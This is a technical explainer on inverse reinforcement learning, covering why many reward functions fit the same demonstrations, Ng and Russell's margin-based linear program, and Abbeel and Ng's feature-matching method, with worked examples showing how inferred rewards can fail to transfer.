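# Margin-Maximizing Reward Inference and Why It Can Favor Rewards That Miss the Task

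## Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, and represents what the agent is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and a program searches for behavior that collects a large total reward. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, according to an introduction on LessWrong. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) offered three algorithms for it and identified its central difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behavior. Any method that outputs a single reward function therefore has to select one of them, and the observed behavior is not enough to tell whether the selection is a good one.

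### States, policies and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of states (for a robot, where it stands and what it carries), actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35. The return of a run is the discounted total of its rewards:

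R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each state. Its value is its average return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. "Environment" here means everything in the setup except the reward, so the same reward can apply in several environments.

Real problems have too many states for a separate number in each, so many methods describe a state by a few measured features. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as their illustration, with features such as whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w their weights. The feature expectations of a policy π are then the average discounted totals of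 each feature:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The value of the policy is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same μ have the same value under every choice of weights, even if they behave differently from moment to moment.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying actions

The obvious alternative to IRL is behavior cloning, which fits a function from states to the demonstrator's actions and uses it as the policy. Cloning doesn't require planning or a theory of what the demonstrator wants. It is a good choice when the environment stays the same and demonstrations are plentiful.

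The argument for inferring a reward, rather than copying behavior, is that a reward can still guide action when conditions change. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that blindly repeating an expert's path down a highway would not work, because the traffic is different each time. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the example of a robot that learns from demonstrations in a simulator and then has to work in the real world, perhaps under extra constraints. A cloned policy contains no information about why the demonstrator turned left, but a planner with the reward can work out what to do when the left turn is no longer available. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) says that a reward can "in principle" transfer to unseen dynamics,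 a qualification that turns out to matter.

Inferring a reward is also useful when the reward is hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify a reward function for driving well. Drivers trade off following distance, speed, pedestrians and lane changes without assigning a numerical weight to any of them.

Some researchers study the reward for its own sake. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists labor economists who watch workers choose between job offers, and health economists who want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit. Econometricians have worked on almost the same mathematical problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice.

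### Why many rewards fit

A learner cannot tell which reward a demonstrator has, even if it sees the demonstrator's complete policy without noise and knows that the policy is optimal.

The zero reward is the simplest example of a degenerate reward, one that fits the data because it does not separate good behavior from bad. If every state is worth nothing, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrated one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction from 2018, calls such solutions "just silly", but no demonstration of optimal behavior excludes them.

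Units are another source of freedom. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no decision. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that adding the same constant to every state is harmless too, so that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. (Their agents act forever. Where a run can end early, a constant bonus per step gives the agent a reason to dawdle.)

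Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any run, the added terms cancel in pairs. The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, not on the agent's actions, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except positive rescaling may make the agent behave suboptimally.

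The guarantee has a condition that is easy to overlook because many methods store the reward as a table over states and actions, with no entry for the next state. The added term is then γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where the average over next states depends on the transition probabilities of one particular environment. Kang writes shaping this way (with the sign of the potential reversed) and shows that no estimator can distinguish the shaped rewards using any amount of data from one expert.

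For example, suppose a robot stands at a junction with a left door and a right door, γ is 0.9, and the potential is 10 in the room behind the left door and 0 everywhere else. Shaping adds 9 to the robot's reward for going left, then subtracts 10 one step later when it leaves the room. Discounted back to the junction, the subtracted amount is also 9, so the two cancel. Now suppose the same table of added rewards is reused in a building where the left door opens on a different room. The robot still gets 9 for going through the door, but it no longer enters the room where the 10 is subtracted. A planner will send the robot left every time, for a reason that has nothing to do with the task. Potential shaping is harmless in every environment only if someone recomputes the added term for each environment's transitions.

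Finally, the observed behavior may not distinguish between two rewards. Amin and Singh drew a maze in which an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. This behavior fits a reward for x alone, but it also fits a reward that gives another square, y, a little value, with the agent passing through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. Moving the walls resolves the ambiguity. In one altered maze the agent's path shows that y has some value, and in another the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental unidentifiability. They contrast it with the ambiguity in the choice of units, which no experiment can remove and which they regard as superficial.

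They also measured how accurately a reward can be inferred from a single environment. On 10-by-10 grids, they gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest 0, then showed a learner the agent's full policy in one maze. They tried 100 random mazes, with ten settings of a standard rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the policy. Even in the best combination of maze and setting, the estimate for the worst square was off by more than 5, when the largest reward was 10. This test measures how accurately the learner recovers the reward values, but a reward with a badly wrong value can still lead an agent to the right square.

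### The feasible set and the selection rule

The feasible set contains every reward function consistent with the demonstrations under a stated assumption about the demonstrator, and it changes with that assumption. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines it separately for optimal and suboptimal experts, and Lazzati and Metelli treat two further models in which the expert acts partly at random, favoring better actions. For example, the zero reward belongs to the feasible set of any optimal demonstrator. It is excluded if the demonstrator is assumed to act less randomly as the stakes grow, because such a demonstrator would choose uniformly at random when nothing was at stake.

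For an optimal demonstrator, the feasible set is a region of reward space defined by linear inequalities, and it is unbounded because any reward in it can be scaled up. Researchers often restrict it by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires the rewards to be nonnegative and to sum to one. This fixes the scale and excludes the zero reward, but it still allows the equally degenerate reward that gives every state and action the same positive number.

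The set of feasible rewards is still large, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not fix this. The demonstrations establish that one policy is best. As *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out, they carry no information about how the other policies score, and the feasible rewards differ in the scores they give those policies.

A selection rule is the criterion by which a method picks one reward from the feasible set. Ng and Russell preferred a reward that "maximally differentiates the observed policy from other, sub-optimal policies". This rule favors a large margin, which is how much better the demonstrated behavior scores than the best alternative under a given reward. Other rules favor the most random behavior consistent with the data, or use a classifier to distinguish the expert from the imitator. Each rule adds something the demonstrations did not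 contain, so two methods can be given the same unlimited data, make no error, and return different rewards.

### Three goals that come apart

Whether ambiguity in the inferred reward matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that ambiguity is not a problem when every reward compatible with the data leads to the same outcome in the given application. People use IRL for at least three purposes, and success at one is often mistaken for success at another.

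One purpose of inferring a reward is to reproduce the demonstrated behavior, or its results, in the same environment. A wrong reward may be good enough for this. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that if a policy's feature expectations are within a small distance ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's under any reward weights of bounded size, including the true ones. Their algorithm therefore need not recover the expert's reward, as they acknowledge.

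Another goal is to recover the reward itself, as the economist wants to. The learner succeeds if it finds the demonstrator's reward up to changes that don't affect behavior in any environment, such as a change of units. Amin and Singh add a sensible exception for agents with a constant reward. Any behavior is optimal for such an agent, so they don't count it as a failure if the learner infers a different reward from what the agent does.

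The third is to accomplish the task in a different environment, which is called transfer. Villin and colleagues measure transfer by a loss, which is the best achievable value in the new environment minus the value of the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward. Both values are computed under the true reward, and the inferred reward is used only to choose the policy. (Their version also includes a bonus for acting randomly.) Lazzati and Metelli observe that rewards from the same feasible set can have different optimal policies in the new environment, so perfect imitation in the old one does not guarantee a small loss.

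A reward misses the task when some behavior that fails at the task scores at least as high as behavior that succeeds. Such a reward may cause no visible problems in the demonstration environment, because the highest-scoring behavior there also happens to complete the task.

### The delivery example

A robot carries parcels in an office building. Two features describe each run: whether the robot delivered the parcel (1 or 0) and the share of its time it spent on carpet. To keep the arithmetic short, these two numbers serve as the feature expectations, with no discounting. A reward is a pair of weights, one for delivery and one for carpet, and a behavior's score is the weighted sum of its features.

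The training building allows three behaviors. The expert's behavior, E = (1, 0.9), delivers the parcel by a carpeted route. Behavior B = (1, 0.1) delivers it by a bare corridor. In behavior A = (0, 0.1), the robot wanders, mostly on bare floor, and never delivers the parcel. The true reward has weights (1, 0), so it depends only on delivery. E and B are therefore equally good, and the expert took the carpeted route by accident or out of habit.

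The robot then moves to a new building, where it has only two possible behaviors. It can deliver over bare floor, (1, 0), or loiter on a carpet, (0, 1).

| Reward (delivery, carpet) | E | B | A | New building: deliver | New building: loiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery alone (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carpet alone (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

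No behavior in the training building scores higher than E under any of these three rewards, so all three belong to the feasible set for an optimal demonstrator. More demonstrations of the same trip would not rule out any of them.

The carpet reward misses the task. In the new building, a robot that maximizes it loiters, and the transfer loss is 1, the whole value of the delivery. A sign of this problem already appeared in the training building, where the carpet reward gives 0.1 both to B, which delivers, and to A, which does not. Yet it is the best of the three rewards for reproducing the expert's behavior. A robot that maximizes it will always take the expert's route, while a robot with the true reward has no reason to prefer that route to the bare corridor.

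## Ng and Russell's linear program

The training building in the delivery example left three very different rewards in the feasible set. Ng and Russell showed that a single system of linear inequalities describes every reward under which the expert's behavior is optimal, and they proposed a rule for choosing among those rewards. The basic method assumes that the learner knows the environment's transition probabilities and the expert's action in every state.

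### The condition for optimality

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the expert's policy π picks one action in each state. Let R and V be column vectors of rewards and values, with one entry per state, where V(s) is the average discounted total reward the expert collects starting from s. Row s of the matrix P_π gives the probability of each next state when the expert acts in s, and P_a is the same matrix for an agent that takes action a in every state.

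The Bellman equation says that a state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V = R + γP_πV

Collecting the terms in V gives (I − γP_π)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R

The inverse exists when γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so row s lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state when the expert starts in s.

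Now let the agent deviate once. In state s it takes some other action a, and afterwards it follows the expert again. It collects R(s) either way, because the reward does not depend on the action, so only the next state matters. The deviation gains nothing if the next state is worth at least as much, on average, under the expert's action as under a. By a standard result in dynamic programming, a policy is optimal exactly when no such single deviation gains anything in any state. That means P_πV ≥ P_aV in every row, for every a. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

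(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Everything to the left of R is known, so each row is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. An environment with n states and k actions has n(k − 1) such inequalities. The feasible set for an optimal demonstrator consists of the rewards that satisfy all of them.

If R = 0, the left side is zero and the condition holds whatever the expert does. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, point out that any constant reward also satisfies it. Each row of P_π and of P_a sums to 1, so a constant cancels in the difference.

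One way to exclude the zero reward and the constant rewards is to replace "≥" with ">". According to *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the strict inequalities hold exactly when the expert's policy is the only optimal one. So they also exclude the true reward whenever the expert had two equally good options, as the delivery robot did with its carpeted route and its bare corridor.

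The condition sometimes rules out almost every reward. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the coefficients of each inequality as a point in space. A reward R is feasible if all the points lie on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to R. If the points surround the origin, no such plane exists, and they conclude that no nonzero reward makes the expert optimal, although constant rewards always do. If the origin lies outside the cloud of points, infinitely many rewards make the expert strictly optimal, and the learner needs a way to pick one.

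### The action-gap rule

Ng and Russell chose the reward that makes the expert's actions look best by the widest total gap. In each state, the gap is the expert's advantage over the second-best action. The program adds up the gaps and subtracts a penalty for large rewards:

maximize Σ_s min_a [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R]_s − λ‖R‖₁

The minimum runs over the actions the expert did not take in s, and ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. The maximization is subject to the optimality condition and to a bound, −R_max ≤ R(s) ≤ R_max. (Strictly, the difference in return is γ times the bracket, but this factor only changes the scale of λ.)

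Without the bound there would be no maximum, because doubling every reward doubles every gap. Zhu and colleagues note that the bound's value, R_max, sets the size of the rewards but doesn't affect which are nonzero. The penalty pushes the rewards of most states to exactly zero, and The Gradient compares it to regularization in supervised learning, where a similar term favors simpler models. Adding one variable per state to represent the minimum turns the problem into a linear program, so standard software can find its global optimum.

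The wide gap and the sparsity don't come from the demonstrations. Martin, in the university lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls them heuristics for removing degenerate solutions, and Komanduru and Honorio describe them as choices that give the program a unique answer. Preferring wide gaps assumes that the expert's alternatives were bad. But many real choices are close, and an expert who barely prefers one route will choose it as consistently as one who strongly prefers it.

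The penalty can also bring back the degenerate reward that the rule is supposed to exclude. If λ is large enough, the penalty on any nonzero reward outweighs the gain in the gaps, and the best answer is R = 0. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for a value of λ at and above which this happens. They recommend searching for a λ just below the point where the answer becomes zero, which gives the simplest nonzero reward.

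### Larger problems and incomplete policies

For continuous states, such as a car's position and speed, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features. The value of the expert's policy is then also a weighted sum, so the optimality condition is still linear, now in the weights.

An infinite state space produces infinitely many inequalities, so the program checks only a sample of states. If the features are too crude to express the true reward, there may also be no choice of weights that makes the expert optimal. The program therefore allows violations and, as Martin's slides show, counts a negative gap double. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) avoids the sampling by deriving a counterpart of the condition for continuous states, with infinite matrices in place of P_π and P_a.

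The third version is for a learner that has only recorded runs and does not know the policy. The Gradient describes it as a loop:

1. Start with a random policy as the only candidate.
2. Estimate the value of the expert and of every candidate from the starting state, by averaging over many runs.
3. Choose the weights that make the expert's value exceed the candidates' values by as much as possible.
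4. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the candidates, and return to step 2.

The loop produces a policy as well as a reward. It compares whole policies from the starting state, not single actions in every state. Abbeel and Ng later built their method on this kind of margin between policies. Every round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

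Recorded runs raise another difficulty if the demonstrator changes its goal partway through. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a snake chases a target around a 48-by-48 grid, and a new target appears each time the snake reaches the old one. No single reward explains the whole run, and the original program is likely to return zero. Zhu and colleagues split the run wherever the target changed and imposed the optimality condition only on the states visited in each segment. Over 2,022 moves and 48 changes of target, the largest inferred reward was in the right square every time. However, they supplied the times of the changes, which a learner watching a real animal would have to estimate.

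### What the experiments tested

The 2000 paper tried the three versions on small problems, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, by the GitHub user Shaz-5, later reimplemented. The first is a 5-by-5 grid where an agent travels from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The second is the mountain-car task, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill and the true reward is −1 per step until it does. The state consists of position and velocity, but the inferred reward could depend only on position, through 26 bell-shaped features. The third is a continuous version of the grid, a unit square with a reward of 1 in one corner region and 0 elsewhere. For this problem, the learner had only sampled runs.

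Shaz-5 found that the inferred reward closely approximated the true reward on the grid and captured its structure in the mountain-car task, and that the solutions in the continuous grid were "reasonable". The Gradient reproduces a figure from the original paper that shows the inferred reward becoming simpler as λ rises.

These problems suit the rule because its penalty pushes most rewards to zero, and most of the true rewards are zero. The Gradient notes that only one state in the grid carries a reward, and the continuous version has a single rewarded region. The tests don't show what happens to a smaller reward along the way.

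Zhu and colleagues ran the program on a larger grid, 16 by 16 with five actions, and gave it the complete optimal policy. The cosine similarity between the inferred reward and the true one was 0.85, where 1 means the same pattern and an unrelated reward would score about 0. The optimal policy for the inferred reward matched the expert's action in 94% of states. The constraints require the expert's action to be optimal in every state, so the other 6% are presumably ties, where the inferred reward makes another action just as good and the planner happened to choose it.

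Ties are more serious when the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio generated 30 random environments with five states and five actions, and another 30 with seven of each. They estimated the transitions from samples, ran the program on the estimates, and found that the resulting reward often failed to make the expert optimal under the true transitions. This is probably because the program maximizes the sum of the gaps, so it can leave some individual gaps at zero, and a small error in the estimates can then make those gaps negative.

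Their alternative selects the reward with the smallest ‖R‖₁ among those for which every gap is at least 1. It succeeded in almost all trials once the number of samples reached the order their theorem prescribes. That number grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and without limit as the expert's advantage approaches zero. The guarantee is that the expert will be optimal under the inferred reward, not that the inferred reward will resemble the true one.

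### A three-state chain

A chain of three states is small enough to solve by hand. The expert always moves right. Moving right from state 3 or left from state 1 leaves the state unchanged. The discount factor is 0.5, and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

An expert in state 3 stays there and collects R3 forever, which is worth R3/(1 − 0.5) = 2R3. Working backwards along the chain gives

V3 = 2R3
V2 = R2 + 0.5 · V3 = R2 + R3
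V1 = R1 + 0.5 · V2 = R1 + 0.5R2 + 0.5R3

There is only one alternative action, so the gap in each state is the value of the state to the right minus the value of the state to the left:

State 1: V2 − V1 = 0.5R3 + 0.5R2 − R1
State 2: V3 − V1 = 1.5R3 − 0.5R2 − R1
State 3: V3 − V2 = R3 − R2

All three must be at least 0. Their sum is 3R3 − R2 − 2R1, so the program maximizes

3R3 − R2 − 2R1 − λ(|R1| + |R2| + |R3|)

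Each reward can now be set separately. Raising R3 from 0 to 1 changes the objective by 3 − λ, which is an improvement when λ is below 3. Lowering R1 to −1 changes it by 2 − λ, an improvement when λ is below 2, and lowering R2 to −1 changes it by 1 − λ, an improvement when λ is below 1. All the resulting rewards satisfy the optimality condition. The last column of the table shows the better state to be in if state 3 becomes unreachable.

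| Reward | (R1, R2, R3) | Gaps in states 1, 2, 3 | If state 3 is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred, λ below 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | 1, 3, 2 | tie |
| Inferred, λ from 1 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1.5, 2.5, 1 | state 2 |
| Inferred, λ from 2 to 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | tie |
| Inferred, λ above 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | tie |
| True reward | (0, 0.4, 1) | 0.7, 1.3, 0.6 | state 2 |

Suppose the true reward is (0, 0.4, 1), so that state 2 has some value of its own. The expert's behavior is strictly optimal under this reward. Yet no λ gives state 2 a positive reward, because the program favors a larger sum of the gaps and R2 enters that sum with a minus sign. A reward in state 2 widens the gap in state 1, where moving right reaches it. But it narrows the gap in state 3 by twice as much, since an agent that turned back would collect the reward in state 2. It also narrows the gap in state 2, because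 an agent that moves left can come back a step later.

Komanduru and Honorio's alternative does not change this. On the chain it returns (−0.5, 0, 1), again with nothing for state 2.

While state 3 is open, none of this affects behavior, because each of the nonzero rewards sends the robot right. If state 3 is blocked, a move to the right from state 2 leaves the robot where it is. Under the true reward, the robot should then go to state 2 and stay, which is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8 if it starts there. With λ between 2 and 3, the inferred reward is (0, 0, 1), under which every policy now earns zero. The planner may therefore leave the robot in state 2 or send it to state 1 for good. In the second case, the robot collects 0.4 once and nothing afterwards, for a transfer loss of 0.4. Zhu and colleagues advise setting λ just below the point where the inferred reward becomes zero, which would select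 this reward.

A λ between 1 and 2 gives a better result, (−1, 0, 1). State 2 then has a higher reward than state 1, so the robot stays in the right place, but only by luck. If the true reward were (0.4, 0, 1) instead, the gaps would be 0.1, 1.1 and 1. The expert would still move right everywhere, so the program would receive the same policy and return the same answer. But with state 3 blocked, the robot should now wait in state 1, and the inferred reward would send it to state 2, again with a loss of 0.4. No rule could get both cases right from this policy alone.

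### Imperfect demonstrators and a bad baseline

The same degeneracy appears in recent work that drops the assumption of an optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses data from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared bound ε on how far its behavior falls short of optimal. A reward is feasible if, under it, every demonstrator stays within its bound. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can shrink but never grow. With one demonstrator and ε = 0, the demonstrator must again be optimal.

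The constant reward still satisfies all of these constraints, and whether a solver returns it depends on how the solver breaks ties. The paper offers several remedies. For example, if someone knows how much one demonstrator outperforms another, the program can require the reward to reflect that difference, which rules out every constant reward.

Another remedy, the coverage penalty, requires any action that no demonstrator took in a given state to have a value at least a fixed amount δ below the state's value. The paper proves that any policy then falls short of the best by at least δ times the share of its discounted time spent on undemonstrated actions, minus the smallest ε. If one demonstrator is optimal and some policy takes undemonstrated actions, this excludes the constant reward. The paper relates the penalty to choosing a reward from the interior of the feasible set, which Lazzati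 and Metelli do by averaging over the set. Like the strict inequality, though, the penalty treats undemonstrated behavior as bad. In the delivery example, nobody demonstrated the bare corridor, so the penalty would exclude the true reward, under which the corridor is as good as the carpeted route.

The last remedy is a selection rule in which the learner picks a baseline policy much worse than the demonstrators, then chooses the feasible reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators' average return and the baseline's. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) had already used such a gap for a single expert, and needed only a few sample runs of the baseline policy to get a nondegenerate reward.

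This rule usefully differs from Ng and Russell's by requiring the learner to name a bad baseline instead of treating every alternative as bad, and the result depends heavily on which baseline it names. In the delivery example, let the two weights be nonnegative and sum to one. If the baseline is A, the aimless wandering, the gap is 1 for the delivery reward and 0.8 for the carpet reward, so the rule correctly selects delivery. The paper suggests a uniformly random policy when no natural baseline is available. A robot that picks among E, B and A at random delivers two times out of three and averages about 0.37 on carpet. Against that baseline, the gap is 0.33 for delivery and 0.53 for carpet, so the rule selects the carpet reward, which misses the task.

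Like the earlier program, the rule tends to produce extreme rewards. In the chain example, suppose rewards are nonnegative and sum to one, the robot starts in each state equally often, and the baseline always moves left. The largest-gap reward is then (0, 0, 1), which again gives state 2 nothing.

The paper tested the largest-gap rule, without the coverage penalty, in two settings, one of which was a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the trip. It measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy, as judged by the inferred reward. In the harder case, each demonstrator knew about only one portal, so all of them were far from optimal. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. For a maximum-entropy method, which fits the reward to how often the demonstrators take each action, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. When the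 demonstrators instead knew more and more portals, the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002 for the largest-gap rule and from 0.594 to 0.330 for maximum entropy.

These are large differences, but the measure cannot detect degeneracy. A constant reward would score a perfect 0 on it.

The second experiment is more informative on this point. The task was arithmetic with five software tools. Each of five demonstrators knew how to use one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned from their work to score solutions. The test was how often the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name, where a constant reward would get 0.5. The largest-gap rule averaged 0.702, and rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323, worse than a constant reward. The paper's explanation is that maximum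 entropy fits the reward to the pooled data, all of which came from suboptimal demonstrators.

The choice of baseline helped a great deal here. The baseline solution had the placeholder in place of every tool, and demonstrators wrote the same placeholder when they didn't know a tool. Their mistakes therefore canceled out of the gap, and only their correct steps counted. According to the paper, a pretrained model would serve as the baseline in practice, and its mistakes may not match those of the people it learns from as closely.

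## Learning driving styles by feature matching

Ng and Russell's loop for recorded runs adds candidate policies one at a time and searches for reward weights under which the expert outscores all of them. Abbeel and Ng turned this loop into an algorithm with a performance guarantee and used it to copy several driving styles on a simulated highway. The guarantee covers the policy the algorithm produces, but not the reward it infers.

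### The algorithm

The learner has k features, each between 0 and 1, and a planner for the environment. The reward is again a weighted sum of the features, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over recorded runs. The expert should be trying to maximize the reward, but doesn't have to succeed.

Like Ng and Russell's method, the algorithm alternates between choosing weights and planning, but it adds a stopping test. In each round, it finds the weights that give the expert the largest lead over every policy collected so far. If that lead is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise, it plans with those weights and adds the resulting policy to the collection.

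Choosing the weights is the margin problem. Written out, it is

maximize t
subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μ_j + t for every collected policy j, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

where ‖w‖₂ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The limit on length does the same job as Ng and Russell's bound on each reward, but it makes this a quadratic program instead of a linear one.

Existing software for support vector machines could already solve this problem. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups of points by the plane with the widest gap on either side. If we label μ_E +1 and every collected policy −1, the vector perpendicular to that plane is w. The inferred reward is therefore a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far. Paul Christiano, in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, prefers to call it a classifier because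 it need not match the reward that anyone cares about.

Geometrically, the largest lead t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest weighted average of the collected policies' feature expectations. A robot can achieve any such average by drawing one policy at random at the start of each run, with the weights as probabilities, and following it to the end. When t is at most ε, as the stopping test requires, some such mixture of policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

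In Abbeel and Ng's method, either a program computes the mixture of collected policies whose feature expectations are nearest the expert's, or a person looks through the policies and chooses one. For any weights of length at most 1, including the true ones, at least one collected policy scores no worse than the expert minus ε, but the algorithm can't identify which one. A mixture may be awkward to use because the robot has to switch between whole policies. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) showed how to convert any mixture into a single policy with the same feature expectations. In each state, the single policy takes each action with the same probability as the mixture does, averaged over discounted visits to that state.

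### The projection method

The projection method needs no quadratic-programming solver. It keeps one running mixture, with feature expectations μ̄, and sets the weights to

w = μ_E − μ̄

The algorithm finds the best policy for these weights, draws a line from μ̄ to that policy's feature expectations, and moves μ̄ to the point on the line nearest the expert's feature expectations. It stops when the distance from μ̄ to the expert's feature expectations is at most ε.

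Each round brings the mixture closer. Let d be the distance that remains. The new policy scores at least as high as the expert under w, because the planner maximizes that score and could have chosen the expert's policy. The new point therefore lies at least as far as the expert in the direction of w. If it also lies a distance s to the side, some mixture of the old and new points is within

d · s / √(s² + d²)

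of the expert, which is less than d. The sideways distance has a limit, since no feature total can exceed 1/(1 − γ). From this, Abbeel and Ng derive a bound on the number of rounds that grows as k/((1 − γ)²ε²), times a logarithm. The argument needs a planner that can do at least as well as the expert under every set of weights.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognized that the projection method is the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard optimization procedure from 1956. It minimizes the squared distance between the mixture and the expert, and w is the direction in which that distance falls fastest. They also proved that the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε) for a variant that can reduce the share of policies added earlier.

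They read the weights w in the inferred reward as showing which features the current mixture has too little or too much of compared with the expert. Once the mixture matches the expert on a feature, that feature's weight drops to zero, however important the feature is to the task.

### The guarantee

Suppose the algorithm returns a policy π whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's. For any weights w of length at most 1, the difference in performance is

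|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first inequality holds by Cauchy-Schwarz, since the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The true weights satisfy the length condition because their absolute values sum to at most 1. So π performs within ε of the expert under the true reward, whatever it is.

For weights of length up to 1, this bound can't be improved. If μ(π) and μ_E are a distance ε apart, using the unit vector from one to the other as the reward weights makes the two policies' values differ by exactly ε. So a learner that knows only the length of the weights has to match the expert on every feature.

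The proof never uses the weights that the algorithm found, so the inequality holds however the planner arrived at π. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this as the method's practical advantage, since matching feature expectations is enough and the true weights can stay unknown. Syed and colleagues went further with a linear program that solves for a policy directly, without computing a series of rewards. On a 128-by-128 grid, it took 80 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's performance, compared with 308 seconds for the fastest of their algorithms that alternate between weights and policies.

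Abbeel and Ng also bounded the number of recorded runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within ε of the expert if there are at least

2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

of them. With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, a guarantee to within 10 points, when returns can reach 100, takes about 100,000 runs. This is a worst case, and the algorithm needed far fewer in practice. Neither bound depends on the number of states, which is why the method can work on large problems with few features. If the features can't express the true reward exactly, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any state.

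### Grid and highway experiments

Abbeel and Ng first tested their algorithm on grids of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks with one feature each. About one block in ten had a positive reward, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. The projection method converged slightly faster than the margin method. The algorithm approached the expert's performance with only a few recorded runs. Three methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more runs, and two of them could never match the expert because they used a single rule for choosing actions throughout each block.

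The comparison scored the algorithm by the value of the best policy in its collection. Identifying that policy requires the true reward, which a learner doesn't have in practice. The grid results therefore show that the collection contains a good policy, but they are weaker evidence about whether a planner using the last set of weights would find one.

The highway had three lanes and a grass verge on each side. The learner's car traveled at a fixed 56 miles per hour, faster than all the others, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five features recorded which lane or verge the car was in, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred lanes further to the right, while the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. Two more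 drivers stayed in the right lane or on the right verge, one avoiding cars and the other hitting them. The last stayed in the middle lane and ignored other traffic.

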